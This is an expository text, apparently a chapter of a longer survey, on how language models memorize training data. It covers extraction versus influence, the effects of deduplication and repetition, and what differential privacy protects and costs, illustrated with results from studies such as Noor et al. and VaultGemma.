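In a language model, the next token serves as the label. If nothing else in the corpus helps predict a token, the model can lower its training loss on that token only by memorizing it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) supports Feldman's conclusion in this setting. The researchers trained language models on artificial languages with known grammars. By the time a model was best at predicting new strings, it had already memorized some of its training strings.

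Self-influence can't show whether models memorize atypical text more than other text, because it measures both things at once. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a separate measure of atypicality, based on how rare a text's words are in the training data. To separate memorization from general ability, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorization only what the reference could not explain:

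memorization in bits = log₂(p / p_ref)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the text, and p_ref is the probability that the reference gives to it. The value is zero if p_ref is at least as high as p. For example, if the reference gives a short phrase a probability of 1/1,024 and the model gives it 1/4, the model has memorized eight bits.

Morris and colleagues applied this to a small model with 20 million parameters, trained on English web text with all duplicates removed. Among the texts that the model had memorized to some degree, those with rarer words were clearly memorized more. The text with the rarest words, a line of Japanese, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

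These texts were atypical only because the corpus was almost entirely English, and they would have been ordinary in a Japanese one. The texts with the rarest words were not secret either. They included a hostel advertisement, a notice that a forum topic had no replies, and a tattoo shop's invitation to customers to bring their own designs.

Morris and colleagues also found that models kept traces of texts they could not reproduce. In some experiments, membership inference scored 0.97 (random guessing scores 0.5), while the extraction rate was zero. As they added more training text, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. This suggests that the model was completing most of the extracted passages by general prediction. Extraction also depends heavily on repetition in the training data, which these experiments deliberately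 removed.

### Unpredictable details in ordinary text

Personal information often appears as an unpredictable detail in an otherwise predictable document. In an email that ends "call me on" followed by a phone number, only the digits are hard to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such details in fine-tuning in *TRAP*, using student essays, medical cases and invented job applications. They trained one model on each half of a dataset and measured how much more probability each model gave to the details in its own half than the other model did. Patterns present in both halves cancel out, so the remaining difference comes from the particular records. On average over random splits, this gives the same result as comparing models trained with and without a record, but it needs only two models.

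Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran an experiment that separated unpredictability from unfamiliarity. The model had to produce a reference number for each job application. The researchers calculated the number from other details in the application, using rules that ranged from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing. When the model could not find the rule, it linked each number to the applicant's name and ID, and could then supply numbers without seeing the application.

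Another experiment mixed a small group of difficult examples into a large group of easy ones. Most of the 2,000 training examples asked for contact details written in the application. The remaining 1% to 10% asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorize it. The smaller this group was, the more strongly the model memorized its numbers. When the group made up 1% of the data, the model memorized its twenty numbers far more than when it trained on those twenty examples alone.

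The difference came from when training stopped. Developers usually stop when the model's average loss on held-out examples no longer improves. A model trained on only the twenty examples reached that point after one pass, since there was no pattern to learn. In the mixture, the average kept improving for several more passes because of the easy examples, and the model saw the twenty numbers again on every pass. The average loss can therefore improve while the model heavily memorizes a few records. This explanation applies mainly to fine-tuning, because pretraining usually passes over most of its data only once.

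Memorization depended on a detail being both uncommon and impossible to work out from anything else. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues replaced the favourite numbers with reference numbers generated by a simple rule, still at 1% of the data, memorization stayed near chance, but it returned with harder rules. The phone numbers and email addresses in the essays fit this description, and the model increasingly memorized them throughout training. It had no general rule to learn for them, and training continued because of the surrounding prose.

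Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in artificial languages. They compared models trained with and without all copies of a string, and found about the same amount of memorization for the most frequent tenth of strings as for the least frequent tenth. The model saw frequent strings more often in training, but those strings also shared more of their grammar with other strings, so the model could predict them fairly well without having seen them.

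### Whether memorized text is sensitive

None of this shows that memorized text tends to be sensitive. Ghosh and colleagues examined strings that earlier research had listed as memorized by Pythia-1B, an open language model trained on the Pile. That research used a recollection-based measure, which counts a string as memorized if the model can reproduce it accurately. The representative strings that Ghosh and colleagues list include filler text, lists of consecutive dates, numbered variables in computer code, a Bible passage and software licences. They concluded that none contained privacy-sensitive personal information.

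One of the licences contains a developer's name and email address. The developer presumably put them there for people who reuse the code, so treating them as harmless is reasonable, though not beyond dispute. A short list also can't rule out that a model has memorized other personal information, and Carlini and colleagues extracted a person's address and phone number from GPT-2. But the list does show that a recollection-based measure can flag a great deal of text that nobody would want to protect.

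Ghosh and colleagues argue that such measures overstate privacy risk, because models can reproduce many strings without having memorized them. For example, almost any capable model can count to a thousand. To test this, they gave 10,000 of Pythia's memorized strings to OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different corpus. OLMo-1B reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and it matched or beat Pythia on 39%. They took this as evidence that the strings were predictable from context.

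That inference is too strong for some of the strings. One is a security code that web developers paste into their pages to check that a piece of software is genuine. A cryptographic function generates the code, so it looks random and cannot be predicted from an understanding of language. OLMo still reproduced it perfectly, most likely because both corpora include some of the many websites that contain the same line. The same explanation probably applies to the Bible passage. OLMo's success shows that these strings are widespread, and therefore not secret, but it does not show that either model predicted them from context.

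Recollection-based measures may also miss sensitive information. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such information is usually rarer and less predictable than other text, so a model is less likely to reproduce it accurately even if training on it has affected the model. They therefore recommend counterfactual measures, such as the memorization score and self-influence, which ignore counting sequences and filler text and can detect a model's dependence on a record it never reproduces.

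This makes counterfactual measures better at detecting memorization, but they still don't identify sensitive information. Ghosh and colleagues could not check whether the strings these measures flag would contain more personal data, because applying the measures to Pythia would have required too much retraining. Morris and colleagues' measure, based on a similar principle, picked out a hostel advertisement. Counterfactual measures can also understate the risk to repeated records, such as the home phone number in the invented corpus. Removing all 5,000 copies at once would reveal the model's dependence on them, but only someone who already knew which number to look for could do that.

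Atypicality is more useful when every record in a dataset is already known to be sensitive. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. In this setting, patients with atypical records are more exposed, but even the most typical X-ray is just as confidential, because all the records come from a hospital.

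If someone replaced one of the phone numbers in the student essays with random digits that belong to nobody, the memorization score would stay about the same, but revealing the number would no longer expose anyone. Atypicality predicts how much a model depends on an example, but not what the example contains.

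## Why repeated text is easier to extract

The strings a model can output word for word are mostly ones that appeared many times in its training data, while the examples it depends on most tend to be unlike anything else in the data. Both findings are well supported, and they conflict only if depending on an example is the same as being able to output it.

### The results of 2022

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They prompted each model with the start of a training passage and generated the most likely token at every step. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Most passages in a random sample have few copies in the training data, so they drew equal numbers of passages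 from each range of copy counts.

Extraction rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and likewise with the logarithms of model size and prompt length. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sampled passages. The largest model reproduced 33% of them from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. General skill at prediction explains little of the extraction. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other text, completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

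Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from language models without a prompt and searched it for passages from the training data. The models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. If output were proportional to training count, they would have generated it ten times as often.

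Kandpal and colleagues left the reason open, but part of it is probably arithmetic. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small gains on each token multiply. If extra copies raise the probability of each token in a ten-token string from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of the whole string rises more than 350-fold:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

How predictable a passage is also affects whether a model memorizes it. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5, a family of Google models trained on C4 to fill in missing words. These models memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Most of the passages in the less repeated group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

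### How deduplication works

Lee and colleagues' exact-matching method joins the whole corpus into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which is a sorted list of the sequence's endings. For the word "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" start with the same three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. In a corpus, the software goes down the list once to find neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. It then deletes the shared passage from one of the two documents and keeps the rest of that document.

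The near-duplicate method looks for five-token runs that two documents share. Checking every pair among hundreds of millions of documents would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals s, the share of their combined runs that both contain. The software repeats this to get 9,000 numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and passes a pair on for closer comparison if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group:

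P(closer comparison) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability is about 0.04% at s = 0.5, 30% at s = 0.7, and over 99% at s = 0.8. The method therefore acts almost like a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8, without comparing most pairs.

Neither calculation uses the meaning of the text. Deduplication lowers the training count of any repeated string it catches, normally to one copy, whether the string is a software licence, a psalm, an advertisement or a page footer with somebody's home phone number.

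The exact method only deletes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, and a phone number is much shorter than that. The method can delete a number that appears in the same footer on 5,000 pages, because the text around it repeats too, but if 5,000 people each type the number into a different sentence, all 5,000 copies stay. Lee and colleagues saw the effect of length in a dataset of single news sentences, 90% of them under 50 tokens. The exact method flagged only 0.76% of the tokens, although 4.86% of the sentences had near-duplicates.

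Deduplication still reduces extraction considerably. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from a model trained on C4 and a million from one trained on a deduplicated version. The first set contained 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, and the second contained 68,090, about 20 times fewer. Carlini and colleagues prompted models trained on the same two versions of C4 and found that deduplication cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It gave no benefit for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the deduplication software had missed many altered versions of them.

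Altered copies also add to memorization, and they are hard to remove. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on books containing artificial 100-token passages they had inserted. They scored membership inference by the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.59 for passages inserted once and 0.90 for passages inserted ten times. It was still 0.87 when they changed four tokens in each repeat. Spacing the four changes evenly made little difference to memorization, but a deduplication rule that looks for 50-token matches would usually miss the copies.

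### Email addresses with up to 50 copies

The 2022 studies mostly relied on repetition already in the data, where a passage with many copies may also differ in other ways from a passage with one. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies. They took 800 email addresses and phone numbers from a dataset of texts with labelled personal details and put each into the fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, alongside 75,000 other examples. In every copy, the model had to supply the address or number from the text that came before it.

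After three passes over the data, Noor and colleagues gave the model the same lead-up text and checked whether the value appeared in its answer. They did this for four open models of one to two billion parameters, training each three times. One of the four, VaultGemma-1B, had gone through pretraining with differential privacy. These are the average extraction rates after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training count | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
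|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Repetition made extraction more likely in every model, but the number of copies needed varied widely. Ten copies made most of the values extractable from Gemma-2-2B but almost none from Gemma-3-1B.

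The original experiment used different values for each training count, so the values with 50 copies might have been easier to learn. To check, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 values at every count. The extraction rate was 0% for one copy, 36% for five, 90% for ten, 95% for 20 and 98% for 50. Repetition itself therefore caused the higher extraction rates, at least in this model.

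The curves also depend on how developers train the model. In other runs, with training settings chosen separately for each model, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 29.8% of the values that appeared only once in its training data, although this rate varied widely from run to run. It reproduced 93.6% of the values that appeared ten times. Developers therefore can't treat any particular number of copies as safe, even for one model.

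Noor and colleagues then tested two defences. Clipping limits how far one example can move the model's parameters in a single step. Differentially private training clips in the same way and adds random noise to each step. Out of 9,600 attempts (800 values, four models and three runs of each), ordinary training led to 2,231 extractions, clipping to 1,382 and differentially private training to none.

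With clipping, extraction mostly took more copies. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipping cut extraction at ten copies from 64.4% to 2.2%, but extraction still reached 100% at 50 copies. In Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised extraction at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The DP result is stronger, and it held when the attackers drew ten random answers for each value instead of taking the most likely one. But 2,400 of the 9,600 attempts were for values with one copy, which were rarely extractable anyway, and only 960 were for values with 50. The formal guarantee also covers one training example at a time, and every copy is a separate example. For a value with 50 copies, the guaranteed protection is much weaker than the protection seen in the experiment, so a better attack might succeed.

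Some of the protection may have come from the models learning less overall. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing is right about a third of the time, DP lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% and VaultGemma-1B's from 54.1% to 32.4%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B still scored 73.8% with DP, down from 86.5%, and nothing was extracted from it.

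### Names that appeared only in the input

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (January 2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues concluded that the frequency of personal data is a poor predictor of unintended memorization. This seems to contradict these curves. One of their models was Llama 3.2 1B, which Noor and colleagues also used, so a difference between models does not explain the disagreement.

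Szep and colleagues worked with 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They fine-tuned a model to read a summary and write the plan for follow-up care. The summaries contained names, but the researchers masked them in the plans, so the model never had to output one. They then compared how often each name occurred in the training data with how often the fine-tuned model produced it. A linear fit explained less than 24% of the variation in extractions (R² = 0.237), and its slope implied about one more extraction for every 21 more occurrences.

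The training task probably explains much of the difference. Noor and colleagues made the phone number the correct answer, so each copy raised the probability of the same answer to the same prompt. In the hospital data, a frequent name might follow hundreds of different phrases, and the correct answer never included it. Fine-tuning taught the model to write masks, which appeared 4,507 times in its test outputs, up from 1,788. Names in letterheads were among the most repeated text in the collection, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times as large.

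Another reason is that names are much easier to guess than phone numbers. For the frequency comparison, Szep and colleagues prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter, and counted any name that appeared anywhere in the dataset as extracted. The fine-tuned model produced 2,088 different names, while the original model, which had never seen the letters, produced 3,974. Many of the extracted names must therefore have been ordinary names that the model knew from pretraining, and there is little reason to expect their frequency in one hospital's letters to predict whether the model produces them. When only the correct name counted and the prompt did not include its first letter, five fine-tuned versions of the model each produced between zero and two names.

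R² can also be low when the relationship is strong. In Noor and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.2-1B, extraction climbs steeply between five and 20 copies and then levels off. A straight line fitted to those 2,400 outcomes has an R² of only about 0.49, even though repetition raised the extraction rate from 0% to 100%.

Szep and colleagues give good reason to doubt that how often a name appears in a real dataset predicts whether a model will output it. Their results are much weaker evidence on whether repetition makes extraction easier, all else being equal. Developers who fine-tune on private records need to know which experiment their own case resembles. A customer-service model trained to write replies that contain account details resembles the experiment with email addresses, while a model that reads medical letters and assigns billing codes is closer to the one with names.

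### Influence and output are different quantities

The memorization score and self-influence both measure how much a single example changes a model. Extraction depends on how probable the text is under the trained model, regardless of which examples made it probable. A text can therefore have high influence but be hard to extract, or the reverse.

The two phone numbers in the invented corpus show how. Suppose that each number has seven digits that nobody could predict, so that an untrained guess gives each digit a probability of 0.1. The number posted once has one chance to affect the model. If it doubles the probability of every digit to 0.2, the whole number becomes 2⁷ = 128 times as probable, a large influence for one message. But its probability is still only

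0.2⁷ = 1/78,125

so an attacker who samples answers at random would need about 78,000 attempts on average.

The number in the footers appears on 5,000 pages, which might raise the probability of each correct digit to 0.99. The model would then output the full number 93% of the time (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93). Deleting any one of those pages would barely change the output, so each page's influence is close to zero. Measured by influence, the number posted once looks more dangerous, even though the number in the footers is the one a stranger can obtain.

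This also resolves the conflict with Feldman's long-tail theory, which concerns how removing one training example affects a model. Repeating a string makes it easier to extract, but it also makes each copy less necessary because any other copy can take its place.

Noor and colleagues tested whether signs of influence can predict extraction. In several models, a recent membership inference method distinguished training values from unseen ones with a score above 0.96. When they used the same method to predict which training values a model would output, it scored 0.544 (chance is 0.5) over all runs without DP noise. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the scores above 0.96 came from runs with other training settings. Under the settings used for the extraction curves, the method's membership scores were between 0.51 and 0.74. A simpler measure, the model's loss on the value, predicted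 extraction better, with a score of 0.691.

The number of training copies would have scored higher than both. Ranking the values for LLaMA-3.2-1B by that number alone gives a score of about 0.96, calculated from the published extraction rates. This is partly because the experiment varied the number of copies widely and kept the values alike in most other ways. Real data is less controlled, as the hospital names showed.

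Deduplication also affects the two quantities differently. In the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, it cut the amount of training text in a model's output by a factor of about 20. Their best membership inference method did almost as well on the training text that still came out (0.87, against 0.88 before deduplication). That method compares the model with another model trained on different data, so it roughly measures influence. A patient whose record appears once in a hospital's dataset may therefore be fairly safe from extraction but still exposed to someone who only wants to know whether the record was there.

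*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides similar but less clear evidence from DNA models. The researchers planted random DNA sequences in the training data of four models. One of them, DNABERT-2, predicted the planted sequences much better than unseen DNA, yet the researchers recovered only about 12% to 15% of them, regardless of the number of copies. But DNABERT-2 was trained to fill in gaps, so a test based on continuing a sequence may not suit it.

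A small model built for the study showed the opposite pattern. Recovery rose from around 10% at one copy to between 88% and 100% at 20 copies, while the planted sequences seemed hardly more predictable than new ones. These results are hard to reconcile. On average, the model did little better on the planted sequences than guessing among the four letters of DNA, so it should not have been able to write out a quarter of them correctly. The recovery test may have been too lenient, because it ranked the true sequence against a list of candidates.

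### Personal data in memorized output

The risk of extracting repeated text depends on what that text contains. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for personal data in text the Gemma 3 models had memorized. The developers sampled passages from all parts of the training data, gave the models 50 tokens of each, and compared the models' next 50 tokens with the original. They counted an output as memorized if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. They then used a scanning tool to search the memorized outputs for personal information. The tool flags text broadly and produces many false positives, but it found no personal information in any model's memorized outputs.

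This is reassuring about ordinary training text, and it agrees with the licences and number sequences that Ghosh and colleagues found among the strings Pythia memorized. It does not show that repeated text is harmless. Google DeepMind had already filtered certain personal information out of the training data, so the search partly measured how well the filter worked. Later training can put such data back. Gemma-3-1B, one of the models that passed the search, also output 61.7% of the email addresses and phone numbers with 50 copies.

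The 50-token rule could also miss short secrets. A phone number is perhaps ten tokens long. If a model completes the number correctly but then departs from the original text, the output does not count as memorized, and the scanner never examines it.

Scanners of this kind are best at finding details with a recognisable format, such as card numbers and email addresses, and this one ignored context. It might well miss a sentence from a family's group chat about a cousin's addiction treatment. It also detected only personal information, so it would not have flagged a widely copied poison recipe in the models' output.

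A low rate of personal data among memorized passages can hide serious individual cases, because most of the text a model memorizes is boilerplate. Suppose a model can reproduce a million passages, and ten of them contain somebody's home address. Those ten are 0.001% of the memorized passages, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Anyone who knows the words that come before one of those addresses could still get it from the model.

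## What differential privacy protects and what it costs

Differential privacy (DP) gives the strongest protection to records that occur only once, which deduplication does not protect, and the developer does not need to know what those records contain. How well DP works therefore depends on whether the information that needs protecting appears in only one record.

### The guarantee

Imagine two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that D contains one extra record, such as an email with Ana's phone number. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

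P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. S can be any outcome that an attacker hopes for, such as all the models that complete "Ana's number is" with the right digits. Adding Ana's email can make that outcome at most e^ε times as probable, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could have any effect, and the model could learn nothing. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

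How much a given factor protects a secret depends on how easy the secret was to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit in terms of κ (kappa), the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without help from the record. If δ is zero, the chance of success with the model is at most the smaller of

e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

An attacker with one guess at seven random digits has a κ of 1 in 10 million, and at ε = 2 access to the model can raise the chance of success to at most 1 in 1.35 million. For a diagnosis that half of a clinic's patients share, κ is 0.5, and the same guarantee allows a success rate of up to 93%. DP therefore protects long random strings far better than yes-or-no facts, although the diagnosis may well be more sensitive. Che and colleagues also include in κ anything that the rest of the corpus reveals, so a secret that other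 documents reveal starts with a high κ and gets little protection.

### How training limits one record's effect

The usual way to obtain the guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the model to lower its loss on that example. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The software draws a random batch, including every example independently with the same small probability.
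2. It computes a separate gradient, g, for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips the gradients. If the length of a gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks that gradient to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. It moves the parameters, θ, by a small multiple, η, of the noisy total.

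In symbols, following Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, one step is

new θ = old θ − η × (Σ g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise)

An accounting program calculates ε for a chosen δ from the sampling probability, the noise level σ and the number of steps. More steps raise ε, while more noise or less frequent sampling lowers it.

Clipping limits how far one example can push the total, and the noise hides pushes of about that size. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives σ as 0.614 for VaultGemma-1B, a Google model with DP pretraining. In one step, a single example could move the total by at most C in any direction, about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. A thousand examples pushing the same way could move it by 1,000C, about 1,600 times that standard deviation. Noise also tends to cancel out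 over many steps, while a push that recurs in batch after batch adds up.

Each example also had few chances to influence the model's weights. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each batch held about 518,000 sequences. The average sequence was therefore used in roughly four of the 100,000 training steps.

These steps don't depend on what the text means, so they apply equally to a private phone number in one email and the number of stairs in a demolished lighthouse.

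### Several copies of one secret

If a secret appears in k records, removing all of them takes k changes to the dataset. Each change can alter a probability by a factor of e^ε, so together they can alter it by e^(kε). The allowance δ also grows, because each further change multiplies what has already built up:

δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

*Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives this version of the rule. Ganesh quotes a looser version that multiplies δ by k × e^(kε).

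The table below gives the tighter rule's figures at ε = 2. The last column shows the highest chance the guarantee allows of guessing seven random digits in one try, ignoring δ.

| Copies | Factor e^(kε) | δ multiplied by | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| 2 | 55 | 8.4 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3,400 | 1 in 450 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 190,000 | 1 in 8 |
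| 10 | 490 million | 76 million | no useful limit |

Five copies of a secret turn a strong guarantee into a weak one, and ten leave a phone number with no meaningful protection. VaultGemma's δ (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) is so small that it would stay below one in a million even at five copies, so most of the weakening comes from the factor. Deduplicating before DP training strengthens the guarantee for every secret whose repeats the software catches, because it lowers k, the number of copies.

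### Why measured leakage stays below the bound

Experiments usually find far less leakage than these figures permit. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at ε = 5, even from values with 50 copies, for which e^(kε) has 109 digits. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar test, with groups of 20 planted records that each appeared between 1 and 64 times. The most repeated records became easy to predict after ordinary fine-tuning but stayed hard to predict with DP-SGD.

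The main reason is that the bound has to hold for the worst possible data and the best possible attacker. Ganesh's analysis assumes the attacker sees the model after every training step. The case that reaches his bound is a model with a single parameter, where the copied examples all push that parameter in the same direction and no other example moves it. A real attacker normally sees only the finished model's answers, and the copies are a few examples among millions that pull the same parameters in other directions. A phone number can also remain hard to extract after a large change in its probability, as with the one posted once in the invented corpus.

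Looseness in the group rule explains less. Che and colleagues derive the exact limit on how much k copies can raise any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a correct answer. For two copies at ε = 2, the exact limit is 0.86, while the group rule gives 0.96. For five copies, both limits are above 0.99.

Leakage can also exceed the reported guarantee if the privacy accounting does not match the software. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that four DP-SGD algorithms leaked more in audits than their stated guarantees allow, because the standard analysis describes a slightly different mechanism. One of the four was the implementation in Opacus, the library Noor and colleagues used to set their noise. Their true ε may therefore have been above 5, though they still extracted nothing.

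### What VaultGemma leaves unprotected

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence. The software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit does not correspond to a document or a person. The developers drew more heavily on some sources than on others, and a single document could enter the training data up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee, so for a sequence that occurred seven times, the factor would be the 1.2 million in the table.

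Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization with 50-token prompts, as the Gemma 3 developers had, on about a million training passages. They detected none in the model trained with DP, while every Gemma model without DP showed some. But they sampled the passages evenly across the training sources, and most passages in such a sample have few copies in the training data.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose about 14,500 passages that were more likely to leak, each occurring at least five times in the Pile with only one continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of them, and for 9.8% with five tries. Gemma 2 2B, trained on the same mixture without DP, scored 10.9% and 13.6%.

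Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm how often these passages appeared in it. Some of the passages may have been predictable, but at least one was not. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, the model supplied the second half. Gemma 2 2B also has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, which may explain part of the gap between the two models. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which was never meant to hide passages with many copies.

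Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. They recommend protecting each user's data as one unit where developers can tell whose data is whose, which is rarely possible with web pages. Even where it is possible, protecting everything Ana wrote as one unit would not cover what her friends wrote about her.

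The same rule applies to hazardous information. If thousands of manuals, forum posts and news reports describe how to make a certain poison, no single document has much influence. DP therefore lets the model learn the method, just as it lets the model learn that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The model does not learn the lighthouse's step count, which only one parish newsletter mentions. DP does better with the laboratory detail in the invented corpus. Only three virology papers state it, so at ε = 2 they could together make any given outcome at most about 400 times as probable, and the model would probably not learn it.

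A developer could protect against a common hazard by treating every document about it as one unit. But the developer would first have to identify those documents by their content, and could then leave them out of the training data instead.

### The cost in facts

A model that learns little from any one document also learns fewer facts. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. The gap was much smaller on a test about everyday social situations, where VaultGemma scored 46% and Gemma 3 scored 49%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so DP may not account for the whole difference. Overall, VaultGemma performed about as well as GPT-2, which was about five years older.

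Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a private model tends to make up false facts where it has not learned the true ones. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI products and related subjects, most of which did not exist when GPT-J's pretraining data ended. They then gave the model each title, had it write the article, split the result into separate claims, and used another language model to check the claims against the real article.

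| Model | AI articles: claims supported | Science articles: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by only 4.8 points, so DP had little gain to remove. Fine-tuning with DP kept about one point of that gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The difference between ε = 16 and no DP on these articles was not statistically significant when Ramesh and colleagues averaged the scores by topic. The other differences between DP and ordinary fine-tuning were significant.

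Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles, at ε = 16 and without DP. Among the articles that had scored well in automatic evaluation, the share of claims supported by the source fell from 54% without DP to 32% with it. The share of true claims fell less, from 51% to 43%.

VaultGemma showed a similar weakness on the science articles, where it scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL (39.1%), a 2019 model that could not have seen them because they all appeared after 2020.

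Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP makes a model less certain of the next token. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the model's probability, and the number grew as ε fell. With the probability spread over more candidates, the model is more likely to produce a wrong name or date. In a toy model they built from word-pair counts, adding noise to the counts steadily increased the share of false statements. Both results fit the idea that the same process causes the errors in large models, but neither proves it.

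In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, varying how often each fact appeared from 1 to 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none.

These thresholds come from five facts at each frequency and should not be applied to other models. Whether a model learns a fact under DP-SGD depends on how many examples in a batch push it the same way relative to the noise, which depends on batch and dataset size. VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2 because it trained on an enormous corpus in very large batches. The experiment still shows that DP can stop a model from learning a harmless fact even after hundreds of repetitions.

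### Who bears the cost

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that DP training lowers accuracy more for minority classes than for majority ones, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. Feldman's long-tail theory suggests that this happens because DP limits the memorization a classifier needs for rare cases such as the kiwi.

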